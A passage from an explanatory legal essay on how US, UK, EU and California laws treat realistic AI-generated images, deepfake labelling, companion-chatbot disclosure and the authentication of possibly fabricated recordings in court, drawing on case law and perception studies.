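The holding protects Anderegg only from the charge of possessing obscene, wholly virtual images at home, and he still faces the charges of producing, distributing and transferring them. It also doesn't decide whether the "indistinguishable" definition in section 2256 is constitutional, because the possession charge didn't rely on that definition.

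Lee wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, so two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. In the concurrence, which appears in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Lee quotes a commentator who calls AI-generated abuse images "virtually indistinguishable" from images of real abuse. Lee recalls Thomas's warning about future technology and writes that, according to some experts, "that day may have arrived". Lee cites testimony that AI-generated images increasingly burden investigators, and a report that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse by making them look computer-generated.

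In the concurrence, Lee also makes an argument that prosecutors had not. Researchers found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators. If people who build such models want real images for training, a market for AI-made images could increase demand for real ones. That would supply the link to real children that the Court found missing in 2002, but Lee acknowledged that the record in the case contained too little evidence to settle the question.

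Thomas had looked specifically for defendants who escape conviction by calling real images fake, but his concurrence cites no such acquittal. Anderegg's case couldn't be an example, because both sides accepted that his pictures were synthetic. Nobody had to judge this by eye, because the sender had told the minor how he made the images and, according to the government, Stable Diffusion was on Anderegg's laptop.

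*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, says the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-made images at today's scale and that their reasoning deserves reconsideration. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026), also of the institute, calls on the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and virtual images.

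### Three fakes under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of a real, identifiable person online, whether that person is an adult or a minor. Prosecutors must prove more than that the image is a convincing fake. If it shows an adult, they must show that the defendant knowingly published it without that person's consent, and that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. They must also show that the image isn't a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or the defendant intended harm. The maximum prison sentence for a forgery of an adult is two years.

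If the image shows a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent, but they must prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

If someone pastes a colleague's face onto another person's body, leaving a visible join, and posts the picture to humiliate the colleague, the picture isn't a digital forgery under the Act. The Act's ban on threatening to publish a forgery wouldn't cover a threat to post it either, because that offence uses the same definition.

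A website might still have to take the crude picture down. Since May 2026, the Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The removal rule refers to an "intimate visual depiction" but doesn't mention digital forgeries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), courts might conclude that Congress used different terms for different things and that the rule doesn't cover fakes, or they might treat a forgery as one type of intimate visual depiction. On the second reading, the rule doesn't require a fake to be convincing, so the colleague could have the picture removed even though posting it isn't an offence under the forgery provision.

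If the same person uses a current generator and gets a picture that passes for a photograph, the picture meets the definition, and the case depends on consent, harm and the other elements. How a jury should apply the realism test is less clear. Jurors in a forgery trial will have heard that the picture is fake before they see it, and knowing this may help them find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They can also study it for much longer than someone scrolling past it, and the viewing-time experiment by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues suggests that longer viewing helps people spot fakes. A fairer test might be to mix the picture with genuine photographs and have people who know nothing about the case sort them.

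A photorealistic image can also fail the test because of what it shows. If the image shows the colleague on the surface of the moon, a reasonable person who views it "as a whole" will know that it isn't a real photograph, however good the rendering is.

The Act doesn't mention labels, so if a convincing picture carried the words "AI-generated", a court would have to decide whether "as a whole" includes them. The defendant could argue that a caption printed across the image is part of it, and that no reasonable person who read the caption would think the picture was authentic. Prosecutors could reply that the definition compares the depiction with an authentic depiction of the person, and that a caption changes what viewers know but not how the person looks. They could add that Congress listed several exceptions, such as reports to the police and medical uses, but none for labelled fakes.

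The defendant's argument is stronger if the label is inside the picture than if it appears only in the text of the post, which isn't part of any "visual depiction". The argument is weaker if the label is small or easy to crop out. Courts sometimes resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, under the rule of lenity. The Congressional Research Service raises this rule in discussing the Act's failure to define "publish", which leaves it unclear whether sending a picture to one person counts. The rule could also help someone who had labelled a fake prominently.

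### What better generators change

Better generators produce more images that meet the realism tests in both statutes, but they also make it harder to enforce any law that requires proof of a real child.

How much harder it is to prove that a picture is real depends on how common fakes are, as well as how good they are. Suppose that jurors cannot tell synthetic images from photographs, and that the prosecution has no evidence other than the picture. If 10% of such pictures are synthetic, there is a 90% chance that this one is real. If half are synthetic, the chance is 50%, and if 90% are, it is 10%. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has no official percentage, but 50% is plainly not enough.

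An expert witness would help, but how much depends on the share of pictures that are synthetic. A hypothetical expert might recognise 95% of real photographs as real and mistake 10% of synthetic images for real ones. If half of all such pictures are synthetic, a picture that this expert calls real has about a 90% chance of being real. The chance falls to about 51% if nine in ten are synthetic.

Convincing fakes also give defendants an argument about what they knew. Rehnquist pointed out in his 2002 dissent that, under an earlier decision, prosecutors must prove that a person charged with possession knew the material showed real minors. A defendant who can't deny that a photograph is genuine may still claim to have thought it was AI-made.

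Prosecutors usually have more evidence than the picture itself. They may be able to identify the child, or to find messages, prompts and software on a device, as they did in Anderegg's case. They can also choose a charge that doesn't require a real child, such as the obscenity offence or one based on paragraph (8)(B).

The wording of paragraph (11) could be a problem for that second route, though, because it refers to what an ordinary person "would conclude", and a person who can't tell the difference may conclude either that a picture is real or that it is fake. In 2003 most people who saw a photorealistic picture probably assumed that it was a photograph. Someone who knows that generators now produce such pictures in huge numbers might conclude that a perfect fake, or a genuine photograph, is AI-made. Taken literally, the test would then exclude a fake that nobody could distinguish from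 a photograph. In signal detection terms, the result depends on viewers' response bias as well as their sensitivity.

A court could avoid this result by giving more weight to the words "virtually indistinguishable". The problem is smaller under the TAKE IT DOWN Act because its definition depends on how the fake compares with an authentic picture, not on whether a viewer would believe it to be fake or authentic.

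### Laws based on consent, identity or apparent depiction

The law in England and Wales puts less weight on realism. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended, covers indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, which are images that appear to be photographs. If such an image gives the impression that the person in it is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists. The wording resembles the "appears to be" language that the US Supreme Court struck down, but British courts don't apply the First Amendment. A separate offence covers possessing certain images that don't look like photographs, such as drawings.

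In England and Wales, the law on intimate images of adults is based on consent. The Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended by the Online Safety Act 2023, makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without that person's consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that the person consents. The basic offence does not require intent to cause harm.

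This law also has a realism test. It covers a computer-made image only if the image appears to be a photograph or film, which is probably a lower bar than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's. A composite with a visible join may still look like an altered photograph, even though no reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from an authentic picture. Labelling the image "AI-generated" would make little difference to the offence, because the person shown still hasn't consented.

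In 2022 Congress also gave people the right to sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether this right covers digital fakes. Some states, such as New York, have laws that expressly cover digitally created or altered images.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill, would create a federal civil claim for digital forgeries. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it compares the image with an authentic one, but it settles how to treat labelled fakes by counting an image as a forgery even if a label or its context indicates that it isn't authentic. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House.

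The table compares these laws. "Real person" means the law applies only if the image depicts a person who exists or was made using one.

| Law | Real person? | Realism test | Main effect of better generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2256(8)(A) | Yes | None | Real images become harder to prove |
| Section 2256(8)(B) | No, but a defendant can escape conviction by proving that nobody used a real minor | An ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor | More images qualify, unless viewers come to doubt everything |
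| Section 2256(8)(C) | Yes, a recognisable child | The child must appear to be engaged in the conduct | Little change |
| Section 1466A, obscenity offence | No | None | Little change |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, forgery offence | Yes, an identifiable person | Indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person | More images qualify |
| England and Wales, pseudo-photographs of children | No | Must appear to be a photograph | More images qualify |
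| England and Wales, sharing intimate images | Yes | A computer-made image must appear to be a photograph or film | More images qualify |

### The free-speech case for keeping a realism limit

Removing the realism test from the TAKE IT DOWN Act would make it a crime to publish a crude composite, if prosecutors could prove the other elements. The Act could then also cover cartoons, paintings and caricatures made with software. Supporters of free speech have reason to object, because viewers can recognise an obviously artificial picture, even a cruel one, as invention or comment rather than a claim that something happened.

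Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that the First Amendment protects AI output in general. Barthold reasons that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. If this is correct, a picture should not get less protection because a machine made it. The government would have to justify each restriction by the harm it prevents, and a realism test is one way to limit a ban to pictures that can deceive.

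The history of the 1996 Act supports keeping the realism test. The government defended the Act by arguing that it covered only images virtually indistinguishable from photographs, and Rehnquist, in dissent, would have upheld it on a similarly narrow reading. Kennedy's majority struck it down partly because its text covered much more. A new law without the realism test could be struck down for the same reason.

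The First Amendment basis for punishing forgeries may be their effect on the real people they depict, rather than their realism. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court held that speech doesn't lose protection because it resembles illegal material. It treated altered pictures of real children differently because they affect those children's interests. By the same logic, the TAKE IT DOWN Act is justified because the pictures it covers use an identifiable person's likeness without consent, which even a crude composite does.

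The Act also protects satire by requiring prosecutors to prove that an image of an adult isn't a matter of public concern. An explicit cartoon of a senator might well count as one, but a cartoon of a private citizen probably wouldn't. The realism limit therefore matters most for artificial-looking pictures of private people, which contribute little to public debate. But "public concern" is vague, so an artist can't be sure how a court will apply it, whereas it is easier to know in advance that nobody will mistake a drawing for a photograph.

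The disagreement is about which harm the law should prevent. If the harm is deception, because employers or relatives may believe the picture is real, then realism is the right test and a prominent label should count in the publisher's favour. If the harm is the sexual use of someone's likeness, neither realism nor labelling matters much, and the present law is easy to evade, because a person who wants to humiliate a classmate can generate a picture that looks like an oil painting instead of a photograph.

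## Disclosure laws that apply when a person would be fooled

The European Union's AI Act requires many of the organisations that produce convincing fakes to label them, though it doesn't ban the fakes themselves. The requirement depends largely on whether a picture, recording or video would pass for real. California applies a similar test to companion chatbots, which imitate human company and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations.

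Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a "deep fake" as an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This is broader than the usual meaning of the word because it also covers fake buildings, animals and consumer goods.

### The duties in Article 50

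Article 50 divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI (paragraph 1) and must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images, audio, video and text (paragraph 2). Deployers that use AI to read people's emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell those people (paragraph 3). Deployers must also label deep fakes and some published text (paragraph 4).

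The rule on text requires a label even when nobody would be fooled. It covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A weather service that posts an AI-written storm warning without such a review has to label it, even if every reader can tell that a machine wrote it.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this exemption covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, unless they regularly earn money from doing so. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

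### What counts as a deep fake

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) break the definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them. The Commission's shorter question-and-answer page lists three because it merges two of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

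The first criterion is resemblance. The content must be very similar to its subject but doesn't have to be identical. The deployer has to consider how many of the subject's distinctive features the content reproduces.

The second criterion is that the subject must be "existing". The Commission reads this very broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, because plausible inventions can deceive people too. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deep fake, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects only identifiable people. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided fall outside the definition of a deep fake, however well the generator renders them.

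The third criterion requires the content to show a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entities" are animals and other living things, and "events" are realistic scenes of any kind. This criterion would probably exclude few, if any, realistic pictures.

The fourth criterion, false appearance, makes this an indistinguishability standard. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, including in how it was made, and truthful if what it shows is factually correct. Because the definition says "authentic or truthful", a false appearance of either is enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The results may be accurate, and the chief executive may have approved every word, but employees could still think they were watching a recording of their boss.

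The company in this example probably doesn't want to deceive anyone, but the guidelines describe the test as objective, so content can be a deep fake without any intent to mislead.

Photorealistic content is more likely to be a deep fake, but deployers also have to consider the message, the setting and what the audience expects. Film audiences don't expect every background to be real, so a scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie isn't a deep fake. But a scene probably is a deep fake if it has a fully AI-generated actor or if AI has made a real actor look younger.

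An advertisement can show a real car in an AI-generated landscape without a label, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deep fake. Correcting the colour or removing a passer-by usually doesn't make a picture a deep fake, but substantially changing the background of a news photograph may.

These examples show that being indistinguishable from the real thing isn't enough to require a label. The film with the generated prairie needs none, even if viewers can't tell the prairie from a real one and their d′ is zero. In the Commission's examples, the requirement seems to depend on whether the audience relies on the fake part.

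Under the AI Act, a label presumably doesn't affect whether content is a deep fake. If it did, a labelled fake would no longer appear authentic, and the duty to label it would disappear. The Act thus avoids the uncertainty about labelled fakes under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule covers a film with a digital replica of a dead actor, or a picture that mocks a politician's decisions. It doesn't apply if the audience might be unsure what kind of work it is. If a deep fake is both creative and informative, the normal labelling rule applies.

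### Whose perception counts

The TAKE IT DOWN Act refers to a reasonable person. The Commission, however, says that deployers deciding whether something is a deep fake have to consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see it, not a hypothetical average person. If the likely audience includes children, older people or people with little digital experience, it may be enough that the content would fool those groups.

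Since older people did worse in Kim and Kim's study, a portrait that most 30-year-olds recognise as artificial could still need a label. Deployers don't have to anticipate every viewer, though. A company that shows a deep fake only in the subscribers' section of its website can ignore people who might see it because someone else shared it.

Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, then asks what an average member of that audience would notice. But if the system is open to the general public, including vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious, the provider can't use the exception.

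The Commission wants to confine the exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. It notes that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, and that someone who knows chatbots exist won't necessarily recognise one. A code-review assistant available only to professional developers qualifies as obvious, as do computer-controlled characters in some single-player games. A helpdesk chatbot that customers may mistake for a person doesn't qualify, and neither does a lifelike robotic pet.

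The two rules also have opposite defaults. Providers of interactive systems have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless they can show that this is obvious, whereas deployers have to label content only if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful. If an online shop's customers can't tell whether the helpdesk agent is a person, the provider has to inform them because the AI isn't obvious, even though they haven't formed a false belief.

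### How better generators affect the three tests

The duty to mark output in a machine-readable way doesn't depend on anyone's perception. The table compares it with the two duties that do.

| | Deep fake label, Article 50(4) | AI notice, Article 50(1) | Machine-readable mark, Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Deployer | Provider | Provider |
| When it applies | The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful | Always, unless the AI is obvious | Whenever AI generates or substantially alters content, with some exceptions |
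| Whose perception counts | The likely audience, including its more easily fooled members | An average member of the likely audience, with extra protection for vulnerable people | Nobody's |
| Effect of better generators | More content needs a label | Fewer systems qualify for the exception | None |

Suppose a bank's website has a talking assistant with a cartoon face and a robotic voice. The assistant isn't a deep fake, and its provider can at least argue that nobody would mistake it for a person. If the provider gives it a lifelike face and voice, customers may think they are on a video call with an employee. The bank then has to label the video as AI-generated, and the provider can no longer argue that the assistant is obviously an AI.

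The picture of the flying sphinx needs a machine-readable mark even though it needs no label. The mark can be a signal hidden in the picture or data attached to the file. The provider must give people a way to check for it. Because viewers can't see the mark, a deployer can't use it in place of a label.

The exceptions to the marking duty depend mostly on what the AI did. Spellchecking, noise reduction, minor cropping and source code don't require a mark. The likelihood of deception matters only a little, in that the Commission accepts weaker marks for some low-risk output, such as what a car's built-in navigation system produces.

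Better generators may still leave some systems and realistic videos outside the two perception tests. The developers' assistant qualifies for the exception because its users know what they are using, and they would know this even if it wrote exactly like a colleague. If viewers of a video channel came to assume that everything on it was AI-made, a new video there might no longer "falsely appear" authentic, however realistic, and so might not count as a deep fake. The US definition of "indistinguishable" has a similar problem if ordinary people start to doubt genuine photographs.

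### Dates and the Code of Practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, but they got no extra time to notify users, and deployers got no extra time to label content. Deep fakes from before 2 August don't need labels retroactively. Text on matters of public interest needs a label if a deployer generated it before that date but publishes it later, unless the exception for human review applies.

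In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, with practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

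Authorities will mainly check whether companies that sign the code are following it. Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply, such as by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to state clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be "misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

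The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service, game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Operators have stricter duties towards users they know to be minors. They must tell these users that the chatbot is an AI even if nobody could mistake it for a human. By default, at least every three hours during a conversation, they must also repeat this and remind them to take a break.

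In July 2025, an earlier version of the bill required chatbots to disclose that they were artificial before any interaction and again every three hours, whether or not users would otherwise be misled, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). By September, disclosure depended on whether a reasonable person would be misled, as the legislature's analysis of the amended bill shows.

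The law firm ZwillGen compares California's notice rule to those in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. The Californian and European rules differ when users are unsure. A user who thinks a companion is equally likely to be a person or a machine doesn't believe that it is human, so California's wording may not require a notice. The EU provider has to give one because it isn't obvious that the companion is an AI. A user who sues in California would also normally have to prove that a reasonable person would be misled, while in the EU the provider has to show that the companion is obviously an AI.

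It is also unclear how much the reasonable person knows. Jones and Bergen's Turing test suggests that a chatbot's messages alone can mislead people. But someone who downloads an app advertised as an "AI girlfriend" has other evidence that a machine is writing to them, so the operator could argue that no reasonable user would be misled. A notice costs much less than a lawsuit, so most operators will probably show one to everybody.

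Newsom signed another law on companion chatbots, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It amends the code section containing the notice rule (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). The law will impose time limits for minors and require chatbots to have built-in mental health resources (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Operators will also have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

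### Do labels help?

One objection to these laws is that people learn little from a label once it appears on much of what they see. Interface, a European think tank, makes a related point in its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), which is that a label shows that AI made something but not whether it is accurate, so harmless pictures get the same label as misleading ones. The Commission's broad reading of "existing" makes this worse, because it extends the labelling rule to realistic pictures of people and places even when nobody made them to deceive.

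Interface also cites two studies that cast doubt on the effect of labels. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Weikmann and colleagues (2025) tested ways of correcting AI-generated visual disinformation, and none effectively reduced how credible people found it or how much they agreed with its false claims.

The second result is more worrying for the deep fake rule. A good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it, so readers who still find it persuasive after seeing the label aren't necessarily making a mistake. But a video is often persuasive because it seems to record something that happened. People who know AI generated it should stop treating it as a record, and if they don't, the label has failed in its main purpose.

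Another objection is that labels make unlabelled fakes more credible. Interface cites no experiment on this, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 realistic videos are AI-made. Companies made 90 and label them all, while fraudsters made the other ten and label none. Without labels, any given video has a 10% chance of being AI-made. Once the companies label theirs, the chance for an unlabelled video falls to about 1.1% (ten of 910).

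An unlabelled video is therefore probably not AI-made, but it is slightly more likely to be fraudulent than a video was before labelling. The chance has risen from 1% to 1.1%, because only harmless videos were labelled. Someone who becomes less careful with unlabelled videos will be easier to defraud. The exemption for private users adds to the problem, since many unlabelled deep fakes on social media will be legal under the AI Act.

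The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* argue for disclosure so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they see. On this view, a label can be worthwhile even if it changes few people's opinions. For example, a customer may want to know that a financial adviser is a chatbot even if the advice is good.

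The guidelines also say that people may stop seeing notices, an effect known as "banner blindness", and advise providers of interactive systems to adapt disclosures to the context and audience. They exempt minor edits and film backgrounds, so visible labels will not be universal. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines in the light of experience. These measures do not deal with fraudsters who leave their fakes unlabelled.

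Very large online platforms could fill part of that gap. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on realistic fakes among the measures these platforms can take against systemic risks, regardless of who made the fakes or with what tools. A platform has to find the fakes before it can mark them, and the machine-readable marks required by Article 50(2) can help if they are still in the file.

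## Recordings offered as evidence in court

A litigant who fabricates a recording won't label it as AI-generated, so courts need another way to decide whether it is genuine. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a recording to authenticate it. Most of the usual methods depend on someone recognising what they see or hear.

### The low threshold in Rule 901

Under Rule 901(a), a party offering a recording needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. At this stage, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the recording is more likely than not genuine. If so, the judge normally lets the jury see it, even if the judge suspects it is fake. The jury then decides whether to believe it.

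Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of sufficient proof, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). A witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what the party claims. Someone who knows a voice can identify it, even if they have heard it only over the telephone. An expert or the jury can compare the item with a genuine sample. The party can also point to distinctive features of the item and the circumstances around it, or show that a system such as a security camera produces accurate results.

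Suppose a landlord sues a tenant over a kitchen fire and offers a phone recording in which the tenant seems to admit leaving the stove on. The landlord's brother, who has often spoken to the tenant, testifies that the voice is the tenant's. His testimony is normally enough for the jury to hear the recording, and nobody has to examine the file.

The brother's testimony is reliable only if he can tell the tenant's voice from a clone. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study in which listeners mistook clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Cross-examination is a poor remedy because it works best on witnesses who are lying or who hardly know the speaker. The brother may be honest and know the voice well, and the more convincingly he explains this, the more the jury will trust a recording that could still be a clone.

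A credible claim that a recording is fake doesn't necessarily change the outcome. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, discussed several such cases in May. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, described one from eastern Virginia in which the court accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video, despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. In another, a New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake, finding that the party offering it had not sufficiently authenticated it. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence isn't a deepfake. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, finds very few such cases so far, with "staggeringly inconsistent" results.

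### How judges, lawyers and lay people do

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested whether the people who decide whether evidence is authentic can tell genuine from synthetic media. According to their abstract on Legal Theory Blog, they asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Participants' overall accuracy was modestly but significantly below chance.

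People performed at chance on images and audio, where they too readily accepted synthetic items as genuine. They did worse than chance on video and text, where they too readily dismissed genuine items as fakes. A jury might therefore believe the landlord's cloned audio and doubt a genuine security video showing how the fire started.

Participants with legal training were no better at spotting fakes, which is a problem for any reform that relies on judges to do so. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst. They became less confident after completing the task, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A judge who warned jurors that fakes are hard to spot might therefore make all of them more hesitant, rather than mainly those who were wrong.

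With 28 items spread over four media, a few unusual videos could greatly change the result for video. People can also score below chance without mistaking signs of authenticity for signs of fakery. If most of the videos in a test are genuine, people who lean towards answering "fake" will score under 50% even if their d′ is zero. In a trial, jurors would also hear witnesses and learn where the recording came from, which could help them or mislead them further.

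Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef studied the kind of photograph that people submit in everyday disputes, such as those of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, published in June 2026, they collected 200 real photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 synthetic counterparts. In an online experiment, 136 lay people each judged ten real and ten synthetic images and could answer "unsure".

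Leaving out the "unsure" answers, 64.8% of their judgements were correct. They recognised 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic, but only 51% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The researchers describe the last two results as indistinguishable from chance. But participants called only 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic, so they were more suspicious of these fakes than of real pictures. Those rates imply a d′ of about 0.3 for Gemini's images and 0.4 for Flux's, which is better than guessing but of little use in deciding a case.

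The kind of evidence changed which mistakes people made. They called 51% of the real receipts fake and missed 29% of the fake ones. With pictures of damaged electronics, they called 31% of the real ones fake and missed 43% of the fake ones. These rates give fairly similar d′ values, about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics. The main difference is response bias, since people leaned towards calling receipts fake and pictures of electronics real. As a result, they called real receipts fake almost as often as they did fake pictures of electronics (51% against 57%).

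Tan and colleagues found that more confident answers were more likely to be right, whereas Wang, Cerrone and Sevier did not. In Tan's study, accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 out of 7 to 82% at a confidence of 7. This may be because the weaker generators made obvious mistakes, which gave people good reason to be sure. If so, confidence would be less useful to a court in judging fakes from the best generators.

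Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth (median 12 seconds) were 72% correct, and the slowest fifth (median about two minutes) were 61% correct. The participants chose their own pace and probably spent longer on the harder pictures, so the result doesn't mean that looking longer makes people less accurate. It is still a reason not to expect much from jurors who spend a long time on a good fake.

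The experiment may also understate the problem, because a forger would pick out the most convincing images, which the researchers didn't do. But participants couldn't zoom in, and a juror or lawyer might be able to.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has drafted Rule 901(c), an addition to the authentication rule for items that a party claims are deepfakes, but hasn't formally proposed it. In 2025, the committee decided to keep the text ready in case problems arose, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts. A separate draft, Rule 707, concerns evidence that openly comes from AI.

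Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains in a note that this means enough information for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. Simply calling it a deepfake isn't enough, because the committee doesn't want every party who offers a video to have to prove that it is genuine.

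Under the draft, if the challenger presents enough evidence, the party offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If that party fails, the jury doesn't see the item. One sentence in the committee's May 2026 report contradicts the draft by assigning this burden to the challenger.

The judge then has to decide whether the item is genuine, rather than whether a reasonable jury could find that it is. Suppose the judge in the landlord's case thinks there is a 40% chance that the recording is genuine, but that a reasonable jury could put the chance at 60%. The recording meets the authentication requirement under Rule 901(a), but under the draft the judge has to exclude it once the tenant has presented enough evidence of fabrication.

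A witness's recognition also counts for less at this stage. The committee says in its note that testimony from a witness with knowledge will ordinarily not be enough to meet the higher standard, because the witness "may well think" that a deepfake is genuine. The landlord would therefore need more than his brother's testimony.

If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still tell the jury that it is fake. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, compared this to a disputed confession. The judge first decides whether to admit the confession, and the defendant can then argue to the jury that the police coerced it. The draft also covers items that normally need no supporting witness, such as newspapers. A challenger generally has to notify the other parties before trial, though the Justice Department expects judges to excuse criminal defendants from this requirement.

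### A fake with nothing to point to

At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how a challenger could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but suggested that a challenger might use other signs, such as which device the item came from or where it was stored among genuine files.

Suppose the landlord's recording is a flawless clone of the tenant's voice. If the tenant is alive, they can at least swear they never said those words. Furman thought a defendant might fairly easily shift the burden with a sworn statement that they were not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If the judge does, the landlord might have to produce the phone, the original file or records showing that the call took place, which a forger may find harder to supply than a convincing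 voice.

If the tenant died in the fire, however, the tenant's family can't testify about a conversation they didn't hear. They can ask for the phone before trial, and the landlord's failure to produce it might raise suspicion. But if the landlord has a plausible reason for no longer having it, the family may have no evidence of fabrication. The judge then applies the ordinary test, which the brother meets by recognising the voice, and the jury hears the fake.

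The draft is therefore more useful to people who know from their own experience that the event didn't happen. It is less useful to an insurer that receives a photograph of a flooded basement, or to a parent who has to answer a recording of a supposed conversation between the other parent and their child.

Software may not supply the missing evidence either. Tan and colleagues gave their images to four AI models, which on average flagged only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and none flagged any of the 200 real photographs. A warning from such a model might therefore help a challenger a great deal, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that an image is real.

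The challenger also has to present evidence that generative AI made the fake. Capra defended this limit by saying that other fakes are much easier to detect. But someone who can show that an event never happened may not know what software produced the recording. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that oversees the drafting panels, asked why the new burdens should apply only to AI fakes and not to all alleged forgeries. Furman wondered about covering every kind of fake, which would also avoid the need to define "generative artificial intelligence". Capra had reservations because this would change settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts.

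Capra also argued that judges would be better gatekeepers than jurors because they see many cases and will gain experience. It is unclear how much they would learn, because a judge who admits a fake will seldom find out, and people don't usually get better at a task if nobody tells them when they were wrong. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier also found that legal training gave no advantage. The draft is more promising if judges ask for phones, original files and call records than if they rely on their own eyes and ears.

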